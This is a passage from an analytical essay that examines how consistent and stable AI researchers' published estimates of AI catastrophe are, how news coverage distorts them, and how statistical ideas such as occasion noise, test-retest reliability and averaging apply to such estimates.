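| Hendrycks | December 2023 | more than 80% | p(doom) | none reported |
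| Yann LeCun, former chief AI scientist at Meta | April 2024 | under 0.01% | p(doom) | none reported |

The undated figures for Musk, Amodei and Yampolskiy, and Hinton's CNN figure, come from a round-up in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026).

### Sorting the pairs

Two estimates from one person can differ because the questions differed, because the person said they had changed their mind, or because one estimate is a range or a rounded version of the other. If none of these applies, the difference is unexplained.

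| Figures | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|
| Hinton: more than 50%, and 10–20% | Different question (own impression or adjusted view) |
| Hinton: 10–20% in 30 years, and 10% in 10 years | Different question (time span) |
| Hinton: 10% in 2023, and 10–20% later | Range or rounding |
| Christiano: 46%, 22% and 10–20% | Different question (event) |
| Christiano: 46%, and 50% | Range or rounding |
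| Christiano: 22% in 2023, and a coin flip in 2026 | Different question (condition) |
| Buterin: 12%, and at least 9% | Different question (event and time span) |
| Amodei: 10–25%, and 25% | Range or rounding |
| Musk: about 20%, and a range of 10–30% elsewhere | Range or rounding, but undated |
| Hendrycks: about 20%, and more than 80% | Announced change of mind |
| Yampolskiy: 99.99%, and 99.9% to 99.999999% elsewhere | Unexplained |

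Hendrycks announced the largest change, much larger than Carlsmith's from 5% to more than 10%. A rational person whose estimate is 20% can assign at most a 25% chance to it ever reaching 80%, so few people should make such a jump. Hendrycks may simply have seen evidence he hadn't expected.

Yampolskiy's figures of 99.9% and 99.999999% differ by less than 0.1 percentage points, but the first gives humanity a 1 in 1,000 chance of avoiding doom and the second a 1 in 100 million chance. Evidence that justified moving from one to the other would need a likelihood ratio of about 100,000, while moving from 1% to 99% takes a ratio of only about 9,800. He may mean both figures only as ways of saying "almost certain".

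Buterin gave both his figures in one interview, so we can use them to check whether his estimates are coherent, but not whether they are stable. They are coherent, because extinction by 2050 is one kind of doom. But they leave at most three percentage points for all other kinds combined, including later extinction and a takeover that people survive. In Christiano's figures, most humans die in fewer than half of the futures that go irreversibly wrong. One reader who compared the two thought Buterin would raise his 12% if he considered the other possibilities.

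In 2024 LeCun called AI doom less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity. Scribner quotes a later post that gives no number, in which he called it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Both can be true, but if nuclear war is the more likely of the two disasters, the later comparison sets a much looser upper limit. His estimate could then have risen a hundredfold between the two statements without contradicting either.

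No pair of statements in the table proves that a speaker contradicted himself. This is only weak evidence of consistency, because a statement that doesn't specify an event or a date is hard to contradict.

### Hinton's 50%, 20% and 10%

Of the two figures Hinton gave in June 2024, more than 50% was his independent impression, and 10–20% was what he believed after weighing the views of others. If he had reached the second figure by taking a weighted average of 50% and the 5% median from ESPAI, a survey of AI researchers, he would have given his own impression between a ninth and a third of the weight.

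Anyone quoting him can choose either figure. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the "more than 50 percent" figure, while most news reports use 10–20%.

In September 2026, BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton whether he would put the risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years above 10%. As NDTV Profit's *10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable* (2026) reports, he replied that nobody knows how to estimate it but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". When she repeated this back to him, he said yes. He also called it "very foolish" to assume that the risk was as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*

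Derbyshire had supplied both the 10% and the decade. Calling someone else's estimate reasonable is also a weaker commitment than making it, and someone whose own estimate is 5% or 20% might also call 10% reasonable.

Even if 10% within a decade was his own estimate, it could fit the 10–20% he had given for 30 years if the risk fell after the first decade. At a constant 10% per decade, the chance of surviving three decades would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so the risk over 30 years would be about 27%, which is above his range.

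The figures fit together if most of the danger comes early.

| Risk over 30 years | Risk in the first decade | Risk in each later decade, if humanity survives until then |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 10% | 6% |
| 15% | 10% | 3% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% |

In the same interview, Hinton gave some reason to expect this pattern. Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) reports that his timeline, apparently for AI becoming smarter than people, was once 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and is now perhaps 10 or less. He also described two possible futures, depending on whether people learn to handle the dangers before they get out of control. If the outcome is decided only once, the risk should be highest around the time such AI arrives and lower afterward. Expecting such AI sooner would then raise the estimated risk for the next ten years without adding much to the estimate for the next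 thirty.

A month later Hinton was back to 10–20% over the next few decades. The Chinese technology site DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* describes the interview, in which he responded to a complaint by Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that his number had no basis in science or research. Hinton answered that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. As a comparison, he said nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over.

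His answer makes the repeated 10–20% weaker evidence of a stable belief. He may hold the same credence each time, or he may remember a number that has worked well as a warning. A survey could distinguish the two by asking him about an event for which he has no well-known answer to repeat, such as an AI takeover by 2045.

### Christiano's list and two headlines

On a podcast, Christiano spoke of "a 50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level, and gave 10–20% for an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. After seeing people misinterpret his numbers, he published his separate figures for takeover, mass death and a ruined future.

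TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* put the 50% figure from Christiano's podcast appearance in its headline. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* covered the same podcast. Someone who saw both headlines could easily have thought Christiano had changed his mind within days.

The figure on his list closest to "50/50" is the 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Of those 46 percentage points, 24 involve no AI takeover, and 26 are outcomes in which most people survive the ten years. A headline about a 50% chance of doom omits these distinctions, as well as the condition that somebody has built human-level AI.

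The 20% headline, by contrast, uses the top of his 10–20% range, although the matching figure on his list, the probability that most humans die because of a takeover, is 11%.

Christiano wrote that he gives different numbers on different days, sometimes because he has considered new evidence but normally because his belief shifts from day to day and a number expresses it only imprecisely. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Going from 33% to 66% multiplies the odds by about four, a bigger change than most of the Harvard audience made after an hour of argument.

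He asked readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", which makes 46% and 50% the same answer. He also advised against deferring to any of them, even the 15% he gave to a takeover by AI systems that humans themselves build, which was the only one that had much to do with his job.

In September 2026 he announced that he had changed his mind, but he gave no number. In a statement published when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, he wrote that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (quoted in Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*).

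Two months later he gave three public lectures. In their introduction to the text of the lectures, Christiano and Wiblin (2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*) put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. That is more than double the 22% from 2023, but the 22% assumed realistic efforts to prevent a takeover. When a reader asked in 2023 about a world that made no such effort, Christiano said about 50%. So his answers to the two most similar questions, more than three years apart, are about the same. The conditions don't match exactly, because a world that rushes might still take some precautions.

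Christiano came to expect powerful AI much sooner. In 2023, Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* gave his timelines as a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that in November 2026 Patel described him as seeing a one in three chance, without a slowdown, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. These are forecasts of AI progress, not of catastrophe, but they show how the risk he sees in the next few years could rise steeply while his estimate for a world that rushes ahead stays near 50%.

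In the lectures, he told his audience in Toronto that the most likely scenario for most people in the room was death in an accident caused by AI, as Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports. The most likely cause of death can still be less likely than all the others combined, so this remark doesn't necessarily mean he put the probability above 50%.

### Bengio's missing step

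In July 2023, Bengio said that he "got around, like, 20 per cent" for the probability that AI turns out catastrophic. According to ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* (2023), he based this estimate on a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade, and a greater than 50% chance that AI itself, or humans using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale.

Multiplying 50% by anything above 50% gives more than 25%, so the result should have been between 25% and 50%, unless the calculation had another step.

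Bengio had described such a step weeks earlier. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asks experts for four probabilities:

- A: within ten years, people know how to build superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone intentionally tells it to do something catastrophic.
- C: if A is true, someone gives it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
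- D: even then, existing defenses protect humanity.

He combines them as

P(catastrophe) = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The middle part is the chance that B or C happens, assuming they are independent. If each has a 30% chance, the chance of at least one is 51%, so two fairly modest probabilities can put this input above 50%.

The inputs ABC News reported don't include D, the chance that existing defenses work. If Bengio's second input was just over 50%, D had to be about 20% for his final estimate to be 20%. If the second input was 70%, D had to be about 43%, and even if it was 100%, D had to be only 60%. None of these values is unreasonably hopeful, although he also wrote that it wasn't clear how well society's defenses against humans would hold up against a stronger intelligence.

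A simpler possible explanation is that he rounded 25% down in conversation. Another is that he allowed for some relevant regulation when he said 20%, whereas the *FAQ* assumes that governments don't introduce any. He doesn't appear to have said which explanation is right.

His forecasts of AI progress can also be compared with each other. In the *FAQ*, he was 95% confident that superhuman intelligence was 5 to 20 years away. A 50% chance within a decade fits that range well, since ten years is twice the lower limit and half the upper one. He also said he had revised his range, which had been 20 to 100 years before ChatGPT and GPT-4.

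### The exchange of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that people there "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

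International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes more of Hubinger's reply. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. He considered the risk from present chatbots low but worried about superintelligence that might result from AI systems improving themselves. Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* notes that the figure was his own and not the company's.

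Hubinger's statement is clearer than most because it specifies an event and a time span. Reporters still changed it within a day or so. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), left out the decade. Maxwell's headline, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026), changed "more than 10%" to "10%", and the article's summary added a condition, "without proper safeguards". The AZB's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Could Pose Existential Risk* said at one point that AI could "eventually" kill all humans. A reader who later collected these articles might conclude that Hubinger had given three or four different estimates.

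Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" is very hard to contradict, because a later estimate of either 15% or 90% would be consistent with it.

Other well-known researchers soon supported the warning, but not all of them described the same outcome. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) includes Christiano, whose statement was about losing control of AI. He wrote that "most people could die" as a result, which is not extinction (Mint, *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns*). International Business Times presents Hinton's 10%, Hubinger's figure, Amodei's 10–25% and Yudkowsky's near-certainty as different numbers "on the same claim". But Amodei's range includes catastrophes short of extinction, and Yudkowsky's near-certainty applies only if somebody builds superhuman AI with present methods.

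Critics objected to the number itself. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that the public takes a senior scientist's percentage as an expert estimate, though nobody has the expertise or evidence to make one. He writes that epidemiologists in the COVID debates could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology, while nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI. He accepts that AI poses serious risks and that researchers should warn people about them, but without what he calls a made-up probability. He also recommends an essay by the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, who thinks it is irresponsible for technologists to spread fear in this way.

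Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* calls for closer scrutiny of the assumptions and mathematics behind "seemingly precise" claims about catastrophe. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suggested to the BBC that some of the statements might be aimed at publicity before possible stock market listings. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, had earlier said that he saw no credible way for humanity to go extinct in the near term.

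The two sides mostly agree that the figures are intuitions. A month before the exchange, Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling. Gold concludes that people should stop giving numbers, while Hinton keeps giving them because he thinks they convey how serious the risk is.

An intuition can still be coherent and stable, so this criticism doesn't show that anyone's estimates are inconsistent, but it does remove one reason to expect stability. An insurer who forgets an accident rate can recalculate it from the records and get the same answer. Unless Hubinger remembered the number he posted, he would have to rely on his feelings again, and he might arrive at a different one.

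### How estimates reach the public

News coverage probably makes estimates look less stable than they are, because a changed opinion is usually more newsworthy than an unchanged one. If ninety out of a hundred researchers kept the same estimate for five years and ten changed theirs, most articles would be about the ten. Examples of people who changed their estimates, like Hendrycks, therefore can't show how common such changes are.

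Interviewers also influence what people say. In February 2026, the streamer and political commentator Destiny appeared on a show about AI doom hosted by Liron Shapira, who asked for his p(doom) about three minutes in. After nearly an hour of discussion, Shapira asked whether he would update it, and Destiny raised it to 5%. He may have learned something from the arguments, but the second question also suggested that the host would welcome a higher number.

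People's statements to the press may differ from their beliefs. Coxon wrote that AI executives try to sound sensible in public but express fear in private. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a forum post about Carlsmith's report, described something similar among researchers. In 2017, the careers organization 80,000 Hours publicly put the risk of a severe AI catastrophe within a century at between 1% and 10%, but private correspondence had convinced the commenter that at least 80% of specialists then put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%.

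Neither Coxon nor the commenter named the people they meant, so others can't check these claims. If the claims are true, some people who seem to have changed their estimates have only become more open about them. For example, a researcher who told a reporter 5% in 2017 and 30% in 2026 might have believed 30% all along.

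## How much information an unstable estimate can carry

Some people who publish estimates of AI catastrophe admit their number depends on the day. Christiano might say 33%, 50% or 66%, and Carlsmith's 2021 estimate varied between about 1% and 10% with his mood. How much a listener can learn from such a number depends on how large its swings are compared with the differences between people, and on what the listener wants to use it for.

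The term "occasion noise" comes from the book *Noise* by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. The book distinguishes three kinds of noise, which strategy+business summarizes in *How noisy is your company*. Level noise is a difference between people's average answers, as when one judge gives longer sentences than another. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases. Occasion noise is variation in the same person's answers, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

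Mara's estimates show level noise if she gives every kind of disaster a higher probability than other people do, and pattern noise if she is unusually worried about AI but not about pandemics.

In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony stresses that noise means *unwanted* variability. If two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, at least one of them is wrong. Disagreement about AI catastrophe is less clearly unwanted, because two people with different evidence can reasonably hold different credences. Occasion noise is unwanted, since Mara has the same evidence on both days and no reason to give two answers.

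### Reliability and its ceiling

Reliability is the share of the variance in a set of answers that comes from stable differences between people. Suppose each answer *X* is the person's stable level *T* plus some noise *e*, which averages zero and is unrelated to *T*. Then

*X* = *T* + *e*

reliability = var(*T*) / [var(*T*) + var(*e*)]

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the same people answer again before anything relevant has changed, and their noise the second time is unrelated to their noise the first time, the expected correlation between the two sets of answers equals the reliability. This is why researchers use test-retest correlations to measure it.

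Reliability limits how strongly the answers can correlate with anything else. Let *Y* be some other measure, such as a person's support for slowing AI development. The noise in *X* has nothing to do with *Y*, so it adds to the spread of the answers without adding to what they share with *Y*. The result is

corr(*X*, *Y*) = corr(*T*, *Y*) × √reliability

No correlation can exceed 1, so corr(*X*, *Y*) can't exceed the square root of the reliability. Answers with a reliability of 0.5 can correlate at most 0.71 with any other measure, and answers with a reliability of 0.25 at most 0.5.

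If *Y* is noisy too, the observed correlation is also multiplied by the square root of *Y*'s reliability. Suppose a survey finds a correlation of 0.40 between people's p(doom) and their support for slowing AI, and both measures have a reliability of 0.64. The square root of 0.64 is 0.8, so the correlation between their stable opinions is 0.40 / (0.8 × 0.8), or about 0.63. A researcher who ignored the noise would underestimate how closely p(doom) is related to support for slowing AI.

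The ceiling applies to things that differ between people, such as their policy views, or to one forecaster's answers about many events. It doesn't apply to the outcome that matters most, whether AI causes a catastrophe, because that outcome will be the same for every respondent and so can't correlate with their estimates.

For judgments about many events, psychologists often use the lens model, which splits a person's accuracy into three factors:

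accuracy = knowledge × predictability × consistency

Accuracy, the correlation between a person's judgments and outcomes, is roughly the product of three things: how well the available information predicts the outcome (predictability), how well the person uses that information (knowledge), and how reliably the person reaches the same judgment from the same information (consistency). The full equation has a further term, which is usually small. Improving consistency helps a lot only when the information predicts the outcome well. Someone who scores 0.9 on knowledge, 0.8 on predictability and 0.7 on consistency has an accuracy of about 0.50, which perfect consistency would raise to 0.72. If predictability were only 0.1, perfect consistency would raise accuracy from 0.06 to 0.09.

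Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, combined 31 studies of human judgment. Accuracy, measured as the correlation between judgments and outcomes, varied widely. It was 0.75 for magazine managers and sales staff who predicted advertising sales, but 0.12 for security analysts who predicted returns. Three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides, and their ratings had a correlation of −0.001 with how long the patients survived. When Kaufmann and colleagues corrected for measurement error and other flaws in the studies, the estimated components of accuracy rose, so noise had made the judges appear to know less than they did.

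### High reliability and loose numbers

Reliability is the share of the variance in answers that comes from stable differences between people, so it can be high even if each person's answers move a lot. Log-odds are the best scale for showing this, because estimates of AI catastrophe range from one in a million to near certainty. Suppose people's stable levels have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, and each person's answers vary around her own level with a standard deviation of 1. The reliability is then 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, which is good by the usual standards of survey research, and the ceiling on correlations with other measures is 0.89.

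But a difference of 1 in log-odds multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7. If Mara's stable level is 10%, about a third of her answers will be below 4% or above 23%, and one in twenty will be below 1.5% or above 44%. Between any two interviews, her odds will change by a factor of more than 2.6 about half the time.

The table keeps her noise the same and changes only how much people disagree.

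| Standard deviation of stable levels | Reliability | Ceiling | Two-thirds of Mara's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 4% to 23% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 4% to 23% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 4% to 23% |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 4% to 23% |

Real disagreement is at least as wide as in the worked example. In the December 2024 ESPAI survey, the middle half of answers ran from 1% to 25%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.6 in log-odds. The middle 90% of the XPT's nonzero forecasts ran from about one in a million to 37%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4. With that much disagreement, even quite erratic forecasters would have a reliability above 0.9.

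The noise of 1 is a guess, but the way some people describe their own estimates suggests it isn't absurd. Christiano's 33%, 50% and 66% have a standard deviation of about 0.7. If Carlsmith's range of 1% to 10% covered his estimate on nine days out of ten, its standard deviation would also be about 0.7. Noise of that size would still typically put their odds off by a factor of two. However, both men are unusually frank about their uncertainty, and neither measured it.

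By contrast, when experts agree closely, their estimates can show low reliability even if each expert's estimate moves only slightly. Zondervan-Zwijnenburg, van de Schoot-Hubeek and colleagues (2017), in *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations*, asked four behavioral scientists how strongly intelligence and school performance were correlated among pupils at a Dutch special school. For pupils with autism, three of the experts gave first estimates of 0.53, 0.68 and 0.73, which are close enough for this to happen. The researchers later retested the experts and called the results promising.

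To judge how far to trust Mara's 10%, a reader therefore needs to know how noisy her own estimate is, as well as how reliable the survey is.

### Telling noise from a change of mind

Among AI researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019, the correlation between their answers was about 0.4. Two surveys aren't enough to separate noisy answers from real changes of belief, but the sociologist David Heise showed in 1969 that a third survey can make this possible.

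His method relies on the fact that real change accumulates while noise doesn't. If Mara's belief drifts, her March answer will be closer to her June answer than to her September answer. If her belief stays the same and only her answers are noisy, her March answer will predict both equally well.

In Heise's model, the correlation between neighboring surveys is the reliability times the stability of people's underlying beliefs over that interval. The correlation between the first survey and the last is the reliability times both stabilities. Multiplying the two shorter correlations and dividing by the longer one therefore cancels the stabilities:

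reliability = (*r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃) / *r*₁₃

In the table, neighboring surveys always have a correlation of 0.60, and only the correlation between March and September differs.

| March–June | June–September | March–September | Reliability | Stability of belief over each interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

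The top row shows noise around fixed beliefs, and the bottom row shows real change reported without noise. A researcher whose data ended in June couldn't tell the two apart.

The method assumes that answers are equally reliable in every survey and that the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the next. People who repeat a remembered number violate the second assumption. The method also assumes that changes of belief don't systematically reverse. If an alarming incident in June raised some people's estimates and reassuring news in August lowered them again, the method would count a sensible response to news as noise.

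The analysis also requires many respondents. With 49, the size of the panel that forecast human-level AI in both 2016 and 2019, a true correlation of 0.60 could easily be measured anywhere from 0.38 to 0.75, and the formula combines three such correlations. With a thousand respondents, the range would be about 0.56 to 0.64. LEAP has asked its question about AI's impact on society twice, so a third round could support such an analysis, though of estimates of the size of AI's impact, not of catastrophe.

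### Shrinking and averaging

Someone who has only one noisy answer can improve on it by moving it toward the group's average. In log-odds, the best guess at a person's stable level is

group average + reliability × (answer − group average)

Suppose the group average corresponds to 5% and the reliability is 0.8. If a person answered 50%, the best guess at their usual estimate is about 36%. If they answered 0.1%, it is about 0.2%. Extreme answers are more likely than moderate ones to be unusually high or low for the person who gave them. For the same reason, if a researcher re-surveys the most worried respondents, their average will probably fall even if nobody has changed their mind.

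The correction predicts what a person would say on another day, not the probability of catastrophe. Its accuracy also depends on the choice of group. Yudkowsky has argued for years that catastrophe is nearly certain, so moving his figure toward the average AI researcher's would make it a worse description of what he believes. At this level of reliability, the correction reduces the typical error in guessing someone's stable level only slightly, from 1 to about 0.9 in log-odds.

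Averaging several answers from the same person helps more, if the noise in each answer is independent. The table again assumes that Mara's stable level is 10% and her noise is 1.

| Answers averaged | Two-thirds of her averages | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% to 23% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 5% to 18% | 0.89 |
| 4 | 6% to 15% | 0.94 |
| 9 | 7% to 13% | 0.97 |

These are averages of log-odds, which treat doubling the odds and halving them as changes of equal size. Answers of 4% and 23% average to 10% this way, but to 13.5% if Mara averages the percentages.

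Experiments on questions with known answers have measured how much accuracy people gain by averaging two of their own guesses. Vul and Pashler (2008), whose experiment Steegen (2014) set out to replicate, asked people general-knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then asked them again without warning. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. The gain was about a tenth of what they would have got from averaging with another person's guess if the second guess came immediately, and about a third if it came three weeks later.

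People may gain more from making a second estimate if they deliberately look for a different answer. Herzog and Hertwig (2009) had students estimate the dates of historical events, then told some of them to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and estimate again. Averaging the two estimates improved these students' accuracy by about 4%, while students who just estimated again gained almost nothing from averaging.

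In the largest test, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) used 1.2 million entries in guessing competitions with prizes. They found that averaging one person's guesses improved accuracy, and improved it more when the guesses were further apart in time. But even the average of many guesses from one person was barely better than the average of two guesses from different people.

In the worked example, if the group's average is correct, a person's squared error in log-odds averages 5, of which 4 comes from her stable level and 1 from noise. Averaging in a second answer from the same person halves only the noise, which brings the total to 4.5, and further answers from her can't bring it below 4. Averaging in a second person's answer instead halves both parts, which brings the total to 2.5.

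Nobody knows whether the group's average estimate of AI catastrophe is anywhere near correct, so adding more people may not make it more accurate. Averaging several of Mara's own answers does give a better description of what she thinks. If she gave them on different days, it also reduces the influence of whatever she had read on any one morning.

### What researchers have measured

Ashton (2000) reviewed studies in which professionals judged the same cases twice, either within one session or a few days to several months apart. The review only included tasks that resembled the judges' everyday work, so estimates of AI catastrophe wouldn't have qualified, since nobody routinely judges extinctions. The studies came mainly from medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources and business. Average reliability varied by field and by whether the repeat came in the same session or later. The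 quality of the studies also varied so much that Ashton called knowledge of the subject "quite meager".

A 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, also titled *Noise*, cites two measurements of how inconsistent professionals are in ordinary parts of their jobs. When pathologists assessed the severity of biopsy results twice, their two ratings correlated at 0.61, which implies a ceiling of 0.78. When software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, their answers differed by 71% on average.

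Probability judgments can be more reliable than this. *An evaluation of the reliability of probability judgments across response modes and over time* (1993) reports an experiment designed to separate random variation from systematic change, such as the effect of practice. Participants gave reliable probabilities with all three methods tested. Their probabilities also fell slightly during the experiment because they became less overconfident. In a simple comparison of early and late answers, that improvement would have looked like noise.

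Noise also affects accuracy in forecasting. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää and colleagues (2021) analyzed geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community to learn why training people in probabilistic reasoning, putting them in teams, and selecting superforecasters made forecasts more accurate. Each could reduce bias, help people extract more information from the evidence, or reduce noise, and noise reduction consistently contributed to all three improvements. But they define noise as any variation unrelated to the outcome, which includes lasting quirks of individual forecasters as well as occasion noise. Superforecasters' advantage therefore doesn't show how stable their own answers are from day to day, especially about AI catastrophe.

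The panels that have asked people about AI more than once weren't designed to measure occasion noise. The researchers in the ESPAI panel answered three years apart, and the XPT's participants argued with one another between forecasts. The closest thing to a quick retest comes from AI Impacts' online polls, where a control argument about AI and music moved people's answers about as much as the real arguments did. But people who answer twice within minutes can easily remember their first number.

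Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, ran a proper retest on language models by asking 241 of them ESPAI's general extinction question, five times each at every reasoning setting the model offered. The median answer was 10%. A single answer had a reliability of 0.54. The average of five answers had a reliability of 0.85, as the averaging formula predicts.

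This measures models, not people. A model starts each run with no memory of the last, and developers build some randomness into how it chooses its words. Kauk also warns that the answers probably reflect published surveys rather than independent judgment.

The result still shows how much reliability depends on disagreement. The models' average answers had a standard deviation of only 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 points for the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question in 2023. Kauk's figures imply that the noise in a single model answer was roughly four points. If the researchers' answers had been equally noisy, their reliability would have been about 0.97, compared with 0.54 for the models.

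### Whether noisy numbers should inform policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard these estimates. By "unreliable" they mean that nobody has good grounds for any particular answer, not that people give different answers on different days. Their objection would therefore apply equally to someone who had said 10% every day for years.

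They see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a skeptic. The first is to point to similar past events, but the comparisons people have tried for AI, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether humans will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The second is to calculate the probability from a trusted theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but no such theory covers technological progress and politics. The third is to rely on personal judgment and cite a good record on other questions, but they don't consider that record evidence of skill on this one.

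They also give a political reason for ignoring the numbers. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that "an expert feels that the risk is 10%" isn't an adequate one. This matters most when a policy burdens some people and not others, such as a limit on releasing open AI models.

In their essay, they suggest that a forecaster's true belief about AI catastrophe is usually a wide range, not a single value. If Mara believes the probability is roughly between 1% and 20%, any number she gives is partly arbitrary, and she could give a different one tomorrow without having changed her mind. They add that common scoring rules penalize a forecaster far more for calling a real danger impossible than for exaggerating a tiny one, so forecasters have a reason to choose from the top of their range. That would make their answers too high, but it wouldn't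 make them unstable.

Listeners add more noise by interpreting the same number differently. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure was about a thousand times lower. They think experts turn vague fears into precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

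Narayanan and Kapoor republished *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* more than two years later with a new introduction, because they thought p(doom) was influencing public debate more than ever. They wrote that the estimates were no more rigorous than before and still not "the result of a validated model or method". They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the forecasting project LEAP.

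Defenders of the estimates reply that people who avoid noisy numbers usually use vaguer words instead. When someone calls a risk "negligible", listeners can't tell whether that means one in a hundred or one in a million. One reader of the essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claims that restricting AI development is unnecessary or that it would make the danger worse.

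Defenders also see changes in an estimate as useful. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, two weeks before the invasion. Anybody who had dismissed the forecast because it kept changing would have missed the warning. But this example is weaker support for paying attention when one researcher's p(doom) doubles, because the Metaculus forecast combined the estimates of a large group, which cancels out much of the individual noise, and the forecasters could watch troops gathering.

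How useful a noisy estimate is to a policymaker depends on the decision. Suppose again that Mara's stable level is 10% and her noise is 1 in log-odds. If the government would act on any risk above 1%, her answer would fall on the wrong side of that threshold less than one day in a hundred. With a 5% threshold, her answer would be on the wrong side almost one day in four, and with a 10% threshold, it would be equally likely to fall on either side.

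Comparisons between people work the same way. If a skeptic's stable level is 0.1% and a worried researcher's is 25%, their answers would come out in the wrong order only if both were extraordinarily far from those levels that day. Two people at 10% and 15% would appear in the wrong order 37% of the time. An interviewer can learn from one answer which camp someone belongs to, but not which of two people in the same camp is more worried.

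These calculations assume that Mara's stable level is worth knowing, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein imagine a team of friends at a shooting range whose shots all land close together but away from the bull's-eye. An observer could predict where the team's next shot would land, but it would still miss the center. The miss is obvious at a shooting range because everyone can see the target, which isn't true of AI risk. If a thousand researchers all overestimate or underestimate that risk for the same reason, averaging their answers will remove nearly all the noise but leave their shared error, and the result will look as steady as a correct one.

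Published estimates could make such errors harder to notice. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that future forecasters might start from the XPT's medians and make only small adjustments, in which case estimates could converge just because people anchor on the same numbers. Something similar may already have happened to language models. Kauk found that models released since March 2026 agree with one another more closely than older ones do, possibly because they share more training data, including published estimates. If people start to repeat well-known figures in the same way, each person's answer will become more stable without anyone having learned anything about AI. Test-retest reliability might even fall, because it depends on how large the differences between people are relative to the noise in their answers, and those differences would shrink.

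## Repairing contradictory estimates and weighting by coherence

Averaging several of a person's answers to the same question reduces noise, but the person's averages for different questions can still contradict one another. Anyone who wants to calculate with those averages then has to change at least one. Coherentizing does this by replacing a contradictory set of probabilities with the nearest set that obeys the rules of probability.

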